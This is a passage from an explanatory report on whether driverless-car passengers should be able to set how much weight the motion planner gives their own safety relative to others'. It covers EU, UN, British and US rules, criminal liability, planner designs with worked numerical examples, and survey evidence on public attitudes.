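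The gap affects what an impartial setting means. Suppose a car with four passengers must either hit a wall and kill them all or hit one pedestrian. If the planner counts people, the car hits the pedestrian. If it compares the two sides without counting, the case is a tie. The passenger weight is 0.5 either way, and the pedestrian in the first version dies because they are outnumbered, not because they are outside the car. The EU and German rules don't clearly forbid deciding on that basis. Someone who chose "impartial" might have meant either version.

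Kirchmair wants legislators to decide. He argues that a general duty to reduce harm can lead to many outcomes, and that a law for software must contain numbers. In his view, the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights neither prohibits nor requires cars that save the larger group, although the state's duty to protect life may favour them. German lawyers mostly reject such cars because the constitution makes human dignity inviolable, but he doubts that this reasoning applies in countries without an equally strict guarantee. He also stresses that a car usually compares probabilities of harm, whereas shooting down an airliner means killing its passengers deliberately.

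He doesn't want manufacturers or private individuals to choose how cars handle dilemmas. He accepts private life-or-death decisions only in emergencies, such as when a person's own life is at stake, and a passenger adjusting a dial at home is not in an emergency. This objection is much weaker against a weight below 0.5.

### The United Nations regulations

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two parallel texts on automated driving systems. One is a global technical regulation, which the forum established on 24 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a collection of the forum's documents and session reports. China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that voted for it, and three countries abstained. The vote doesn't bind manufacturers directly. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical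 Regulation* (2026), by the American road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start bringing all or part of the text into its own rules, or to give written notice of why it can't.

The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to an agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. In early December 2026 it was still legally a draft. A United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July gives the countries in the agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had expected this to take about a month.

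According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft global text requires that the car's driving not cause a collision, and that when a collision is unavoidable the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The draft sets no numerical performance requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the forum that both texts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the car is safe, and monitoring after sale.

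Neither Sidley nor NHTSA mentions a rule on choosing between lives or ranking occupants against other people. A collision's severity most naturally includes everyone's injuries, so the quoted requirement best fits a car that weighs everyone's safety equally. But the requirement doesn't set a weight, and a manufacturer could try to defend one slightly above 0.5 in its safety case.

### Britain and the United States

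The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a driverless vehicle on the roads of Great Britain only if it can travel safely and legally. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out ten draft principles for judging this. None concerns a choice between lives. The closest is Principle 6, under which a vehicle should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and other road users, while avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under Principle 7, it should take particular care around the people most at risk in a collision, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

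Unlike the EU rule, which concerns how a car ranks lives, the British draft concerns how much risk each group ends up with. A passenger weight of 0.9 might well fail the British test because cyclists would bear much of the added risk, while a weight of 0.55 might pass if its effect were too small to measure.

Whether passenger-first cars would disproportionately increase the risk to other people depends on what the government compares that risk with. If impartial driverless cars would halve the danger to cyclists and passenger-first cars would cut it by only 40%, cyclists would still be safer with passenger-first cars than they are with human drivers, so there would be no increase to call disproportionate. The department writes that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group, but this doesn't settle whether a group may receive a smaller share of the improvement.

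Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on dilemmas in the United States in 2023. His example is Arizona's 2021 law, which requires driverless cars to obey traffic law and, if the driving system fails, to reach a condition that reduces the risk of a crash. An American manufacturer could therefore offer a passenger-first dial without breaking any rule written for dilemmas. The country's vote for the global regulation doesn't change that, because NHTSA would first have to add the text to American rules, and the severity requirement that Sidley quotes sets no limit on favouring the passenger.

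### Who is liable for a chosen setting

Approval rules determine which settings a manufacturer may offer. If somebody dies, a court may also have to decide whether to punish the person who chose the setting. The main defence would be necessity, which protects people who cause harm to escape a greater or comparable danger. According to Contissa and colleagues, legal systems commonly require that the accused faced a present danger of serious bodily harm, did not voluntarily cause it and could not otherwise avoid it, and that the act was proportionate to the danger.

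They apply the defence to the three crashes from Bonnefon and colleagues. The table gives their conclusions for a human driver who did nothing to cause the danger, for a programmer, and for a passenger who set a dial in advance.

| The car must hit | Driver who stays on course | Programmer who makes the car stay on course | Passenger who chose the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians or one passer-by | Defensible, because the driver lets people die and does not actively kill | Doubtful | The setting has no effect, and the car should minimise deaths |
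| One pedestrian, or a wall that kills the passenger | Necessity applies | Depends on the country | Necessity may apply |
| Several pedestrians, or a wall that kills the passenger | Necessity applies | Not defensible anywhere | Necessity may apply |

The programmer has the weakest defence because they are in no danger and have time to think. In the crash with the passer-by, a driver can say that they only failed to intervene, but a programmer deliberately chose the option that kills more people. In the crash between one pedestrian and the passenger, some countries may extend the necessity defence to someone who acts to save another person. Contissa and colleagues cite the philosopher Santoni de Sio, who argues that the law does not generally allow killing an innocent person to save others. Where the defence doesn't extend that far, programming the car to swerve is as doubtful as programming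 it to stay on course, because the programmer chooses between two lives either way.

The passenger's position is better because their own life is in danger. Contissa and colleagues think necessity may therefore excuse a passenger who put themselves first, since the passenger foresaw this danger when setting the dial.

Foresight could equally count against the passenger, because there was no present danger when they set the dial and they could have avoided the later choice by picking another setting. Proportionality is also a problem, and Contissa and colleagues themselves doubt that the defence would cover their example of a passenger who values their own life at 99 times a stranger's.

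The German Ethics Commission is also stricter about human drivers than the table is. It holds that a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, even if the emergency excuses the driver from blame. Such a judgment is made afterwards, in light of special circumstances, so the Commission doubts that anyone can turn it into a general rule for programming.

In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver unable to stop, with people straight ahead and on both sides. He asked whether the law could punish the driver for steering into one of them, and answered "certainly not". Kirchmair points out that Kohler was asking whether to punish one individual after the event, whereas legislators have to decide beforehand how all cars should behave. So even if a court excused a passenger, a manufacturer would not necessarily be allowed to sell the setting the passenger used.

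Contissa and colleagues expect an illegal setting to make the manufacturer liable as well as the passenger, because the manufacturer built a dial that allowed it. For vehicles under the EU regulation, illegal settings probably include any weight above 0.5 in an emergency. Otherwise, they think a dial would add nothing to the manufacturer's ordinary liabilities. The manufacturer's safest course is to lock the upper half of the dial.

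A generous setting can also create liability if the person who chose it wasn't alone in the car. Suppose a parent chooses 0.2, the car swerves to save a pedestrian, and the parent's child dies in the back seat. The parent cannot claim to have acted to save themselves, and would have to argue that they were saving a stranger, which is the form of necessity that many countries may not accept. The table doesn't cover this case because it assumes only one passenger's life is at stake.

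Necessity protects a passenger from punishment but not from paying compensation, so insurers would be interested in the setting. Passengers and insurers would both need proof of what the passenger chose. The EU regulation requires the car to record the start and end of every emergency operation and any collision it detects, with the time and the software version, but not the passenger's setting. A manufacturer that offers a dial should therefore store each choice with its date and the passenger's approval at the confirmation step.

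## What a passenger setting changes in the motion planner

A legal limit of 0.5 or 0.6 affects how the car drives only through the motion planner's calculation. Engineers and philosophers have proposed several calculations, and each requires a different input from the passenger: a single number, a number with a ceiling, or a choice between moral theories. The planner's design therefore has to be settled before the questions for passengers are written.

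### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor call their three-position dial the ethical knob. On the altruistic setting, the car always sacrifices its passenger to save people outside. On the egoistic setting it always does the opposite, and on the impartial setting it causes as few deaths as possible.

Three positions are enough if the car knows for certain who will die. If it knows only probabilities, the two extremes become absurd, since an egoistic car would run over a pedestrian to spare its passenger a one-in-a-million chance of death. Contissa and colleagues therefore also describe a continuous knob whose position is the passenger weight *x*. For each manoeuvre, the car multiplies the endangered person's weight by their probability of dying, then picks the manoeuvre with the lower result.

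In their example, swerving has a 0.5 probability of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 0.9 probability of killing a third party. At a passenger weight of 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves, which has the lower score. If the third party's risk is 0.7 instead, going straight scores 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the car goes straight. An impartial car, with a passenger weight of 0.5, would still swerve, because swerving scores 0.25 and going straight scores 0.35. The table also includes a weight of 0.7.

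| Passenger weight | Swerving | Going straight, third party's risk 0.9 | Going straight, third party's risk 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 (car swerves) | 0.35 (car swerves) |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.36 (car swerves) | 0.28 (car goes straight) |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.27 (car goes straight) | 0.21 (car goes straight) |

If swerving gives the passenger a risk *p* and going straight gives the third party a risk *q*, the car swerves as long as the setting *x* is below a switching point of *q*/(*p* + *q*). The switching point is 0.64 when the third party's risk is 0.9 and 0.58 when it is 0.7, so a car set to 0.6 swerves in the first case and goes straight in the second. Passengers choose how much their own risk counts relative to somebody else's, without knowing the switching point of any future crash.

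The example assumes that each manoeuvre endangers only one of the two people. In traffic most manoeuvres put some risk on both, and the natural extension is to add up the weighted risks of each manoeuvre. In the earlier case of a car passing a cyclist while a van approaches, holding its line puts a risk of 8 in a million on the cyclist and 0.5 in a million on the passenger, while moving over puts 2 in a million on each. The weighted totals are equal at *x* = 0.8. A passenger who chose 0.6, or even 0.75, would get the same manoeuvre as an impartial one, because the setting changes the choice only when the options are close in weighted risk.

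### Counting people

When several people are at risk, Contissa and colleagues multiply each side's score by the number of people on it. In their example, the car has four passengers and two third parties are in its path, with the same individual risks as before (0.5 and 0.9) and the same weight of 0.6. Swerving now scores 4 × 0.30 = 1.20 and going straight scores 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. The car chooses the lower score and goes straight, although it swerved when there was one person on each side. An impartial car, with a weight of 0.5, would also go straight, because swerving would score 1.00 and going straight 0.90. The car would swerve only if the weight were below about 0.47.

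Because the planner counts people, the same setting protects a full car more than a car with one occupant. Somebody who chooses 0.4 while travelling alone, meaning to favour pedestrians, may find that the car favours its occupants once three friends get in. The conversation with the passenger should cover this, or the planner should compare the two sides without counting the people on each.

Another approach, proposed by the philosopher Derek Leben and based on John Rawls's theory of justice, is for the car to pick the manoeuvre that keeps the highest risk to any one person as low as possible. Suppose going straight gives one pedestrian a 0.9 chance of death, and swerving gives each of three passers-by a 0.6 chance. Adding up the risks favours going straight, with 0.9 expected deaths against 1.8. Leben's rule favours swerving, because 0.6 is lower than 0.9.

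Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Someone who didn't know which of the four people they were would face a 22.5% chance of death if the car went straight and a 45% chance if it swerved. The researchers think the rule is easier to defend for certain injuries that differ in severity, such as one person losing the use of both legs or three people each losing the use of one, though they call even that conclusion very debatable. Their objection seems right for deaths. A passenger weight doesn't settle the matter, because it sets how much harm to one side counts relative to the other but doesn't specify how to combine harms to the people on each side.

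### How the weight affects speed

All these examples involve a choice between swerving and going straight. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues from an engineer's standpoint that braking, rather than evasive action, should be the default in a crash. A car that followed this rule would never weigh the risk to a pedestrian in deciding whether to swerve, so a passenger setting would affect only ordinary driving.

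The two weights in the knob's formula add up to 1, so raising the passenger's weight lowers everyone else's. This fixed sum doesn't affect the choice between two options in a crash, which depends only on the ratio of the weights. But in ordinary driving the planner also compares risk with delay and comfort, so lowering the weight on other people's risk can make the car take more risk with their safety to avoid a delay.

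Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian who may step off the kerb. Slowing down takes four seconds and removes a risk of 2 in a million for the pedestrian, while the passenger is equally safe either way. The planner applies a penalty of 0.2 for each second of delay, so the penalty for slowing down is 0.8. At a passenger weight of 0.5, the penalty for the pedestrian's risk is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so the car slows down. At a passenger weight of 0.7, the pedestrian's weight is 0.3 and the penalty is only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the car keeps going. A passenger who chose the higher setting for more protection is no safer and arrives only slightly earlier, while the pedestrian faces the extra risk.

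An engineer can avoid this by leaving the third party's weight at its impartial value of 0.5 and raising only the passenger's. For a setting of 0.6, the passenger's weight would be 0.75, which keeps the ratio at 1.5 to 1. The car would then trade one person's risk against another's as the passenger asked, and would still slow down for the pedestrian as before. For a setting that favors other people, the engineer would leave the passenger's weight alone and raise everybody else's. Two cars with the same setting can therefore drive differently, depending on how their engineers turned it into weights.

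Researchers can also confuse safety with time when they define what the person in the car wants. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) scored four ways of dealing with a cyclist who rides at 5 km/h on a road where double solid lines forbid overtaking. The policymaker's score rises when the car keeps to its lane, the driver's when it saves time, and the cyclist's when it leaves a wide gap and doesn't stay behind for long. With the three scores weighted equally, overtaking with the smallest gap ranked best and staying behind ranked worst.

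The ranking changed considerably with the weights, but in this scheme giving the passenger more weight makes the trip faster, not safer. The small gap probably scored well because the scores are averages over the whole manoeuvre, so a brief close pass lowers the cyclist's score only slightly, while a long wait lowers both scores. Suryana and colleagues also multiply the total by a factor that shrinks as the weights become unequal and reaches zero if anyone has no weight. The factor is the same for all four trajectories, so it can show that the weights are unequal but can't change which trajectory ranks first.

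Some drivers can already choose how their car trades time against caution. In late 2025 Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a human must supervise, offered profiles ranging from Sloth to Mad Max. Tesla described their speed and lane changes but didn't mention whom the car protects in a crash. A faster profile can still shift risk onto other people. If it doubled the penalty for delay in the pedestrian example, slowing down would carry a penalty of 1.6, and even an impartial car would keep going. A manufacturer that limits the passenger weight to protect pedestrians should check that its driving profiles don't undo that protection.

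### Egoistic, altruistic and collective planners

The simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues give the best indication so far of what the full range of the knob would do in ordinary traffic. Their risk score, which they call a risk cost, is the expected severity of a collision, averaged over the other road users and added up over the next stretch of driving. They call the self-protective planner egoistic (a passenger weight of roughly 1), the one that considered only other people altruistic (roughly 0), and the one that averaged the two collective (roughly 0.5).

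The match is only rough because the altruistic and collective costs also depend on how well other people can predict the car. A car that overtakes through someone's blind spot may have an accurate view of the other vehicle, but the other driver doesn't know the car is there. No good model of this exists yet, so the researchers tried low, moderate and high levels of uncertainty. They ran each of the 683 scenarios seven times, with three runs each for the altruistic and collective versions, one per uncertainty level, and one run for the egoistic version.

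Switching from the collective (impartial) version to the egoistic one cuts the car's risk cost by about 7% to 8% and raises the risk cost for each of the other road users by about 9% to 29%. The egoistic version is the most extreme passenger-first setting. The study has no results for intermediate weights such as 0.6, where both effects should be smaller.

The percentages have different baselines, so a passenger cannot subtract one from the other. The combined risk cost is a better guide, and on that measure the collective version did as well as or better than the egoistic version at every level of uncertainty. It was also only slightly slower, covering an average of 51.7 to 52.0 metres in the 547 T-junction scenarios, compared with 52.3 for the egoistic version.

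The altruistic version did worst overall because it reduced other people's risk too little to offset the extra risk to the car. Other people's risk cost was not consistently much lower than under the collective version. One would expect this if the two sides' risks overlap. A collision involves both vehicles, so a planner that tries to protect its own passenger already avoids most of the collisions that would hurt others, which leaves the altruistic version few more to prevent.

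At T-junctions the altruistic car also drove less far than the collective car, covering between 46.4 and 51.2 metres, and was closer on average to the nearest vehicle. Some of this may be because the simulated vehicles followed fixed paths, whereas real drivers would often slow down for a car waiting in an awkward place. Even so, a passenger who turns the knob to zero out of kindness may take on a lot of risk without helping others much. The simulations support a minimum setting above zero but don't show where it should be.

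### A planner with several ethical principles

The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues has no passenger weight. Besides the maximum acceptable risk, it follows four principles, each of which adds a term to its risk score:

- the average risk of everyone involved
- the average difference in risk between each pair of people, so that unequal distributions cost more
- the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is
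- a deduction for the risk of people who are responsible for the danger

An impartial planner treats the passenger as one person among the others. Its harm estimates still differ greatly for people inside and outside the car, because they depend on how much a collision changes each party's speed. If a car of 1,900 kg hits a standing pedestrian of 80 kg at 10 metres per second, the formula gives a change of 9.6 metres per second for the pedestrian and 0.4 for the car. The pedestrian's estimated harm therefore has far more influence on the planner's decision, even without any instruction to favour pedestrians.

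Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated scenarios with this planner, weighting all principles equally, and compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, risks to the car were similar under both planners, but risks to third parties, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower under the ethical planner. This fits the pattern in the collective-risk study and extends it to people outside vehicles. The results for simulated crashes are less clear. Harm to third parties was about the same under both planners, which the researchers attribute to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

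Tolksdorf and colleagues report that Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. An example with invented numbers shows how they can conflict. One manoeuvre gives the passenger a risk of 1 and a cyclist a risk of 3, and another gives each of them a risk of 3. The second is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist. But with equal weights, and leaving the other two terms aside, the first scores 2 for average risk and 2 for inequality, a total of 4, while the second scores 3 for average risk and 0 for inequality. The planner chooses the second because its total is lower.

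Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a serious problem for a passenger setting. The obvious place for a passenger weight is the first term, the average, but in this example even a weight of 1 there would only make the two manoeuvres tie at 3 each. A passenger who asked for absolute priority might still get three times the risk, with no benefit to anyone. Whoever adds a passenger setting to this type of planner has to decide whether it overrides the other principles or works within them, and then tell the passenger.

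Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner considers risk only from the car's point of view. They are right about uncertainty, because the planner doesn't estimate how well others can predict the car. Their claim that it also ignores differences in severity is harder to accept, given the harm formula. Suryana and colleagues report a further complaint that ethical planners in general are not transparent about how designers choose principles and resolve conflicts between them.

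Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights of the principles open. They regard user choice as an important requirement but also want a social consensus among all road users. They planned to ask people which weights they prefer. Passengers would then have to give several numbers instead of one, including how much inequality matters to them compared with total risk, which few people could readily answer.

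In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) use the risk measure from Geisslinger's planner to train a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Training rewards the network for driving well while keeping its accumulated risk score below a threshold. The score has an "ethical" and a "selfish" version. The trained network picks a target position and speed, which conventional software turns into a smooth path.

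When a car's motion planner is a trained neural network, the weight shapes the training and can't be adjusted directly afterwards. To offer passengers a choice, the manufacturer would have to train a separate network for each setting, or train one network that receives the setting as an input. Either way, it would have to test each setting separately, which is a practical reason to offer only a few.

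### Claims, valences and moral profiles

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) describes ethical valence theory, in which every road user has a claim to safety. The claim is stronger the more seriously the car might injure them. Each person also has a valence, an extra weight based on a category such as age group or type of road user. When the car cannot satisfy every claim, it follows a rule called a moral profile.

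In normal driving, the valence multiplies the penalty for getting close to somebody, so the car leaves more room or slows down for people with a high valence. If every available action leads to a collision, the planner compares expected harm instead. It estimates each person's harm from their vulnerability and the change in their speed, and multiplies it by the probability. One possible rule then adds up everyone's expected harm, weighted by valence, and picks the action with the lowest total. If all passengers have a valence of *x* and everybody else has 1 − *x*, this rule is the ethical knob with injuries in place of deaths.

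Other profiles need more than the knob's single weight. The risk-averse altruist protects whoever has the highest valence, as long as the danger to the passenger is not severe. This probably describes many generous people better than a low weight on their own safety does. At a weight of 0.2, the car would accept a 90% chance of killing its passenger to spare a pedestrian a 40% chance of death, because 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 is less than 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Someone who chose 0.2 because they would gladly risk a broken arm for a stranger would not want this. The planner can prevent it by also using a limit on the risk to the passenger, set by the passenger.

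Another profile minimises the largest expected harm, but the car must keep to the traffic code and must not endanger uninvolved people, for instance by driving onto the pavement. The second restriction resembles the German Ethics Commission's rule about non-involved parties. A passenger setting would then affect only the choice among manoeuvres that meet both restrictions.

The theory's main weakness is that its results depend on valences nobody has fixed. Valences for age or sex would also break the European ban on weighting people by personal characteristics. Evans and colleagues suggest defining standard cases with desired results, then searching for weights that produce them. This is much like inferring a passenger's preferred weight from their answers.

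*Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) proposes a third design, in which the passenger picks a moral theory on the car's screen. The six options include utilitarianism, altruism and ethical egoism. Each option ranks the same eight concerns, such as harming as few people as possible or not harming passengers. The only difference between altruism and egoism is that altruism puts people outside the car first, while egoism puts its passengers first.

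Millan-Blanquel and colleagues criticise the knob because a very egoistic setting would protect the passenger from even a tiny risk by endangering a pedestrian. Their own ranking has the same problem if the car applies it strictly, since a ranking doesn't set how much risk to one person is acceptable to reduce another's. They limit egoism to cases with as many passengers as people outside, because they hold that one life cannot outweigh two. They had not yet tested the rankings in a simulation. A weight and a ceiling seem more useful than the name of a theory for a car that makes decisions using probabilities.

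### What a single weight leaves out

The knob's formula counts only deaths. Replacing the probability of death with expected harm includes injuries, but somebody must then decide how bad each injury is. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking death against a lifelong disability. Their scale uses the probability of an injury that doctors would class as at least serious, so a badly broken leg and a death count as the same kind of event. A passenger who would accept a broken leg to save a stranger, but not death, cannot express that preference in this planner. Capping the passenger's risk doesn't help unless the planner can distinguish the two outcomes.

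Fault is also missing. Many people might accept some risk to themselves to protect a pedestrian on a crossing, but not to protect someone who ran across a motorway. Geisslinger's planner accounts for this with its deduction for responsibility. It calculates which places a road user could reach without breaking traffic rules, and counts them as responsible for a possible collision outside that area. Drivers of heavy vehicles carry a small share of responsibility whatever they do, because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic.

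The deduction for responsibility works like a change in the passenger weight. Suppose an impartial planner takes 30% off the risk of a pedestrian who crosses on red. The pedestrian's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.35 while the passenger's stays at 0.5, which is the same ratio as a passenger weight of 0.59. A car with the setting locked at 0.5 would then favour its passenger, and it is uncertain whether that satisfies the European rule on lives outside the vehicle. The deduction could also be unfair, since software can't easily tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running away from an attacker. The 2,000 simulations left out responsibility because the simulated traffic did not react to the car, so the deduction's effect is unknown.

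A single weight also doesn't distinguish between the people in the car, which may matter more to a parent than anything else about the setting. Contissa and colleagues expect passengers to turn the knob when a child is on board, but this raises the protection of every occupant, including the adults. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues include a separate concern for children and incapacitated people in the car, reasoning that healthy adults, unlike children, can knowingly accept the risk of the trip. But this concern ranks high under only one of their six options, a version of duty-based ethics, and a parent who picked altruism would get no special protection for the child.

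The simplest remedy is to store a separate setting for trips with children and let an adult select it when booking. The car then doesn't have to estimate passengers' ages, and an adult's choice to accept more risk to protect others doesn't automatically apply to a child who never agreed to it.

### Errors larger than the setting

The planner estimates the probabilities that every calculation so far takes as given, and errors in those estimates may have a larger effect than a change in the setting. Raising the setting from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. An impartial car that underestimates a pedestrian's risk by a third behaves exactly like an accurate car set to 0.6, and one that underestimates it by half behaves like an accurate car set to 0.67.

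Errors in the planner's risk estimates distort the comparison between passengers and other people only if they affect the two sides differently. If the planner mistakenly doubles its estimate of everybody's risk, the comparison stays the same, although the car will be more cautious overall. Random errors in both directions, unlike a consistent bias, also tend to even out over thousands of journeys, so a setting could have a real average effect even if it led to the correct choice in few individual manoeuvres.

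Some evidence suggests that the errors are large. Tolksdorf and colleagues started with the prediction network from Geisslinger's planner and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident about the first moments of a prediction. Whenever a prediction exceeded a limit on acceleration, they instead assumed that the vehicle would keep its speed and rate of turn. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that their risk estimates cover only uncertainty about where others will go, not errors in detecting them or controlling the car. Both are research systems, and a commercial robotaxi may predict much better.

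At T-junctions in the collective-risk study, the assumed uncertainty affected the average distance travelled more than the passenger's setting did. Switching from the egoistic to the altruistic version at low uncertainty shortened the distance by 1.1 metres. Keeping the altruistic version and raising the assumed uncertainty from low to high shortened it by another 4.8 metres. In a merging scenario, the collective version accelerated into a narrow gap when the researchers assumed low uncertainty, and dropped back behind the second vehicle when they assumed more. The passenger's setting was in effect the same both times, so the change in manoeuvre came from the uncertainty value, which the researchers had to choose by hand.

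With errors this large, there is little point in asking a passenger to choose between 0.55 and 0.60. A few well-separated positions, each with a ceiling on the passenger's own risk, would better match the planner's accuracy. Where the law caps the weight at 0.5, three positions might be enough: 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2. To spare someone else one unit of risk, the car would accept up to 1, about 1.9 and 4 units of risk to its passenger, respectively.

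## What people say about protecting passengers

Surveys give some idea of how many people would accept a dial that stops at 0.5. Nearly all of them describe crashes in which someone is certain to die, so they are better evidence of general attitudes than of the exact weight anyone wants.

### Six American studies

Bonnefon and colleagues ran their six online surveys between June and November 2015. The respondents were Americans who do small paid tasks on the website Mechanical Turk, and each earned 25 cents. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an easy question about the scenario, typically about 10% of respondents.

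In the first study, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents also rated how manufacturers should program cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. They were less sure that manufacturers would program cars to minimise casualties; 67% expected it, and the median rating was 70.

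The second study, with 451 respondents, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of lives saved and was already strong at five.

These altruistic-sounding answers are compatible with a passenger weight well above 0.5. If the planner counts people and every death is certain, a car with one passenger swerves to save *n* pedestrians whenever the weight is below *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.83 for five pedestrians and 0.91 for ten. Someone who values their own life at five times a stranger's could therefore approve of dying to save ten people and still want a setting that the European rules probably forbid.

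The case with one pedestrian is more informative about how much weight people give to passengers' safety, but is also ambiguous. An impartial person would see it as a tie, and might reject sacrificing the passenger only because the car has to swerve. The 77% who didn't approve probably include both impartial people and people who put passengers first.

The third study asked 259 people to imagine another person in the car with them, in some cases a family member. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which ran the same study on language models, describes one version, in which you and a family member are crossing a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can either hit them or break through a barrier and fall into the river, killing you both. Respondents approved less of sacrificing the passengers when one was a family member, but their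 average rating was still above the middle of the scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 66.

Their answers about buying a car were very different. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them. People weren't very enthusiastic about the protective car either, so part of their reluctance was about driverless cars in general.

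In the fourth study, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, to show how moral each algorithm was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy it. An algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for purchase.

The last two studies dealt with regulation. The fifth asked 376 people about cases in which a human driver or an algorithm could make the sacrifice to save one or ten pedestrians. Respondents were more willing to have the law enforce the sacrifice for algorithms than for human drivers, but average agreement was below the midpoint in every version. Agreement was highest for an algorithm saving ten people, with an interval of 33 to 46. In the sixth study, with 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a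 driverless car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues warned that this gap reflected opinion at the beginning of a public debate and might not last. A law could also change people's views. In a randomised survey experiment, the legal scholar Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, told some respondents that the law required cars to minimise casualties without favouring their own passengers. This made them more likely to judge that sacrificing the passenger was morally required. Fewer people may therefore oppose a mandate once it exists than object to it beforehand.

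### Passengers and pedestrians in the Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, is the largest survey, with 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw 13 crashes in a session, each with two possible outcomes, and clicked the one they preferred. The crashes varied in nine factors, including whether the car spared passengers or pedestrians.

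Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) list the size of each effect in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*. Each effect size is the difference between the probabilities of sparing the two kinds of character, averaged over everything else in the scenarios.

| Preference | Difference in probability |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young people over elderly people | 0.49 |
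| Pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| People of higher social status over lower | 0.35 |
| Fit people over unfit people | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

A difference of 0.10 means that visitors spared the pedestrians about 55% of the time and the passengers about 45%. The number of people at risk and their ages mattered about five times as much. Passengers are therefore likely to ask who the other people are, how many there are and whether they are crossing legally. A passenger weight includes none of this information, and European law forbids the car from acting on age.

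Awad and colleagues grouped countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters and found that the weak preference for pedestrians was about the same in all three. Some later papers nevertheless cite the experiment as showing that the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, favours pedestrians more.

The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. They also judged each crash from outside the car, and people's answers can change when they imagine being inside it. The average doesn't show how strongly individuals feel. A difference of 0.10 could come from millions of people with a slight preference for pedestrians, or from two large groups with strong, opposite views.

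### Offering a personal setting in Britain and Japan

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, tested something closer to the proposal. In 2021 and early 2022, they surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan, and let them choose a program that would always save the greater number, always save the occupants, always save pedestrians or pick at random. Few wanted the random option.

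When asked which program all cars should have, 55.3% of the British respondents chose one that saves the greater number of people, and 54.6% of the Japanese respondents chose one that saves pedestrians. The table shows which program they would buy for themselves.

| Program respondents would buy | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Save the occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |
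| Save pedestrians | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Save the occupants, if a young relative often rides in the car | 57% | 40.2% |
| Save pedestrians, if a young relative often walks near traffic | 50% | 74.3% |

Respondents' answers about what they would buy stayed fairly close to their answers about what was moral until a relative was involved. They then moved towards whichever program would protect that relative. If the dial were capped at 0.5, 23% of the British sample would not find the setting they wanted, compared with 57% of people thinking of a child in the back seat.

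Takaguchi and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the national difference, including communitarian values in Japan, news coverage of elderly drivers hitting pedestrians, and lower car ownership. Their survey doesn't test these explanations.

Before hearing about crash programs, 74% of the British respondents and 82% of the Japanese said they were likely to buy a driverless car. If every car had to use the same program, the most acceptable one in the UK would be saving the occupants, which would attract only 47% of respondents. In Japan it would be saving pedestrians, which would attract only 60%. Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that cars with a personal ethics setting would attract the most buyers.

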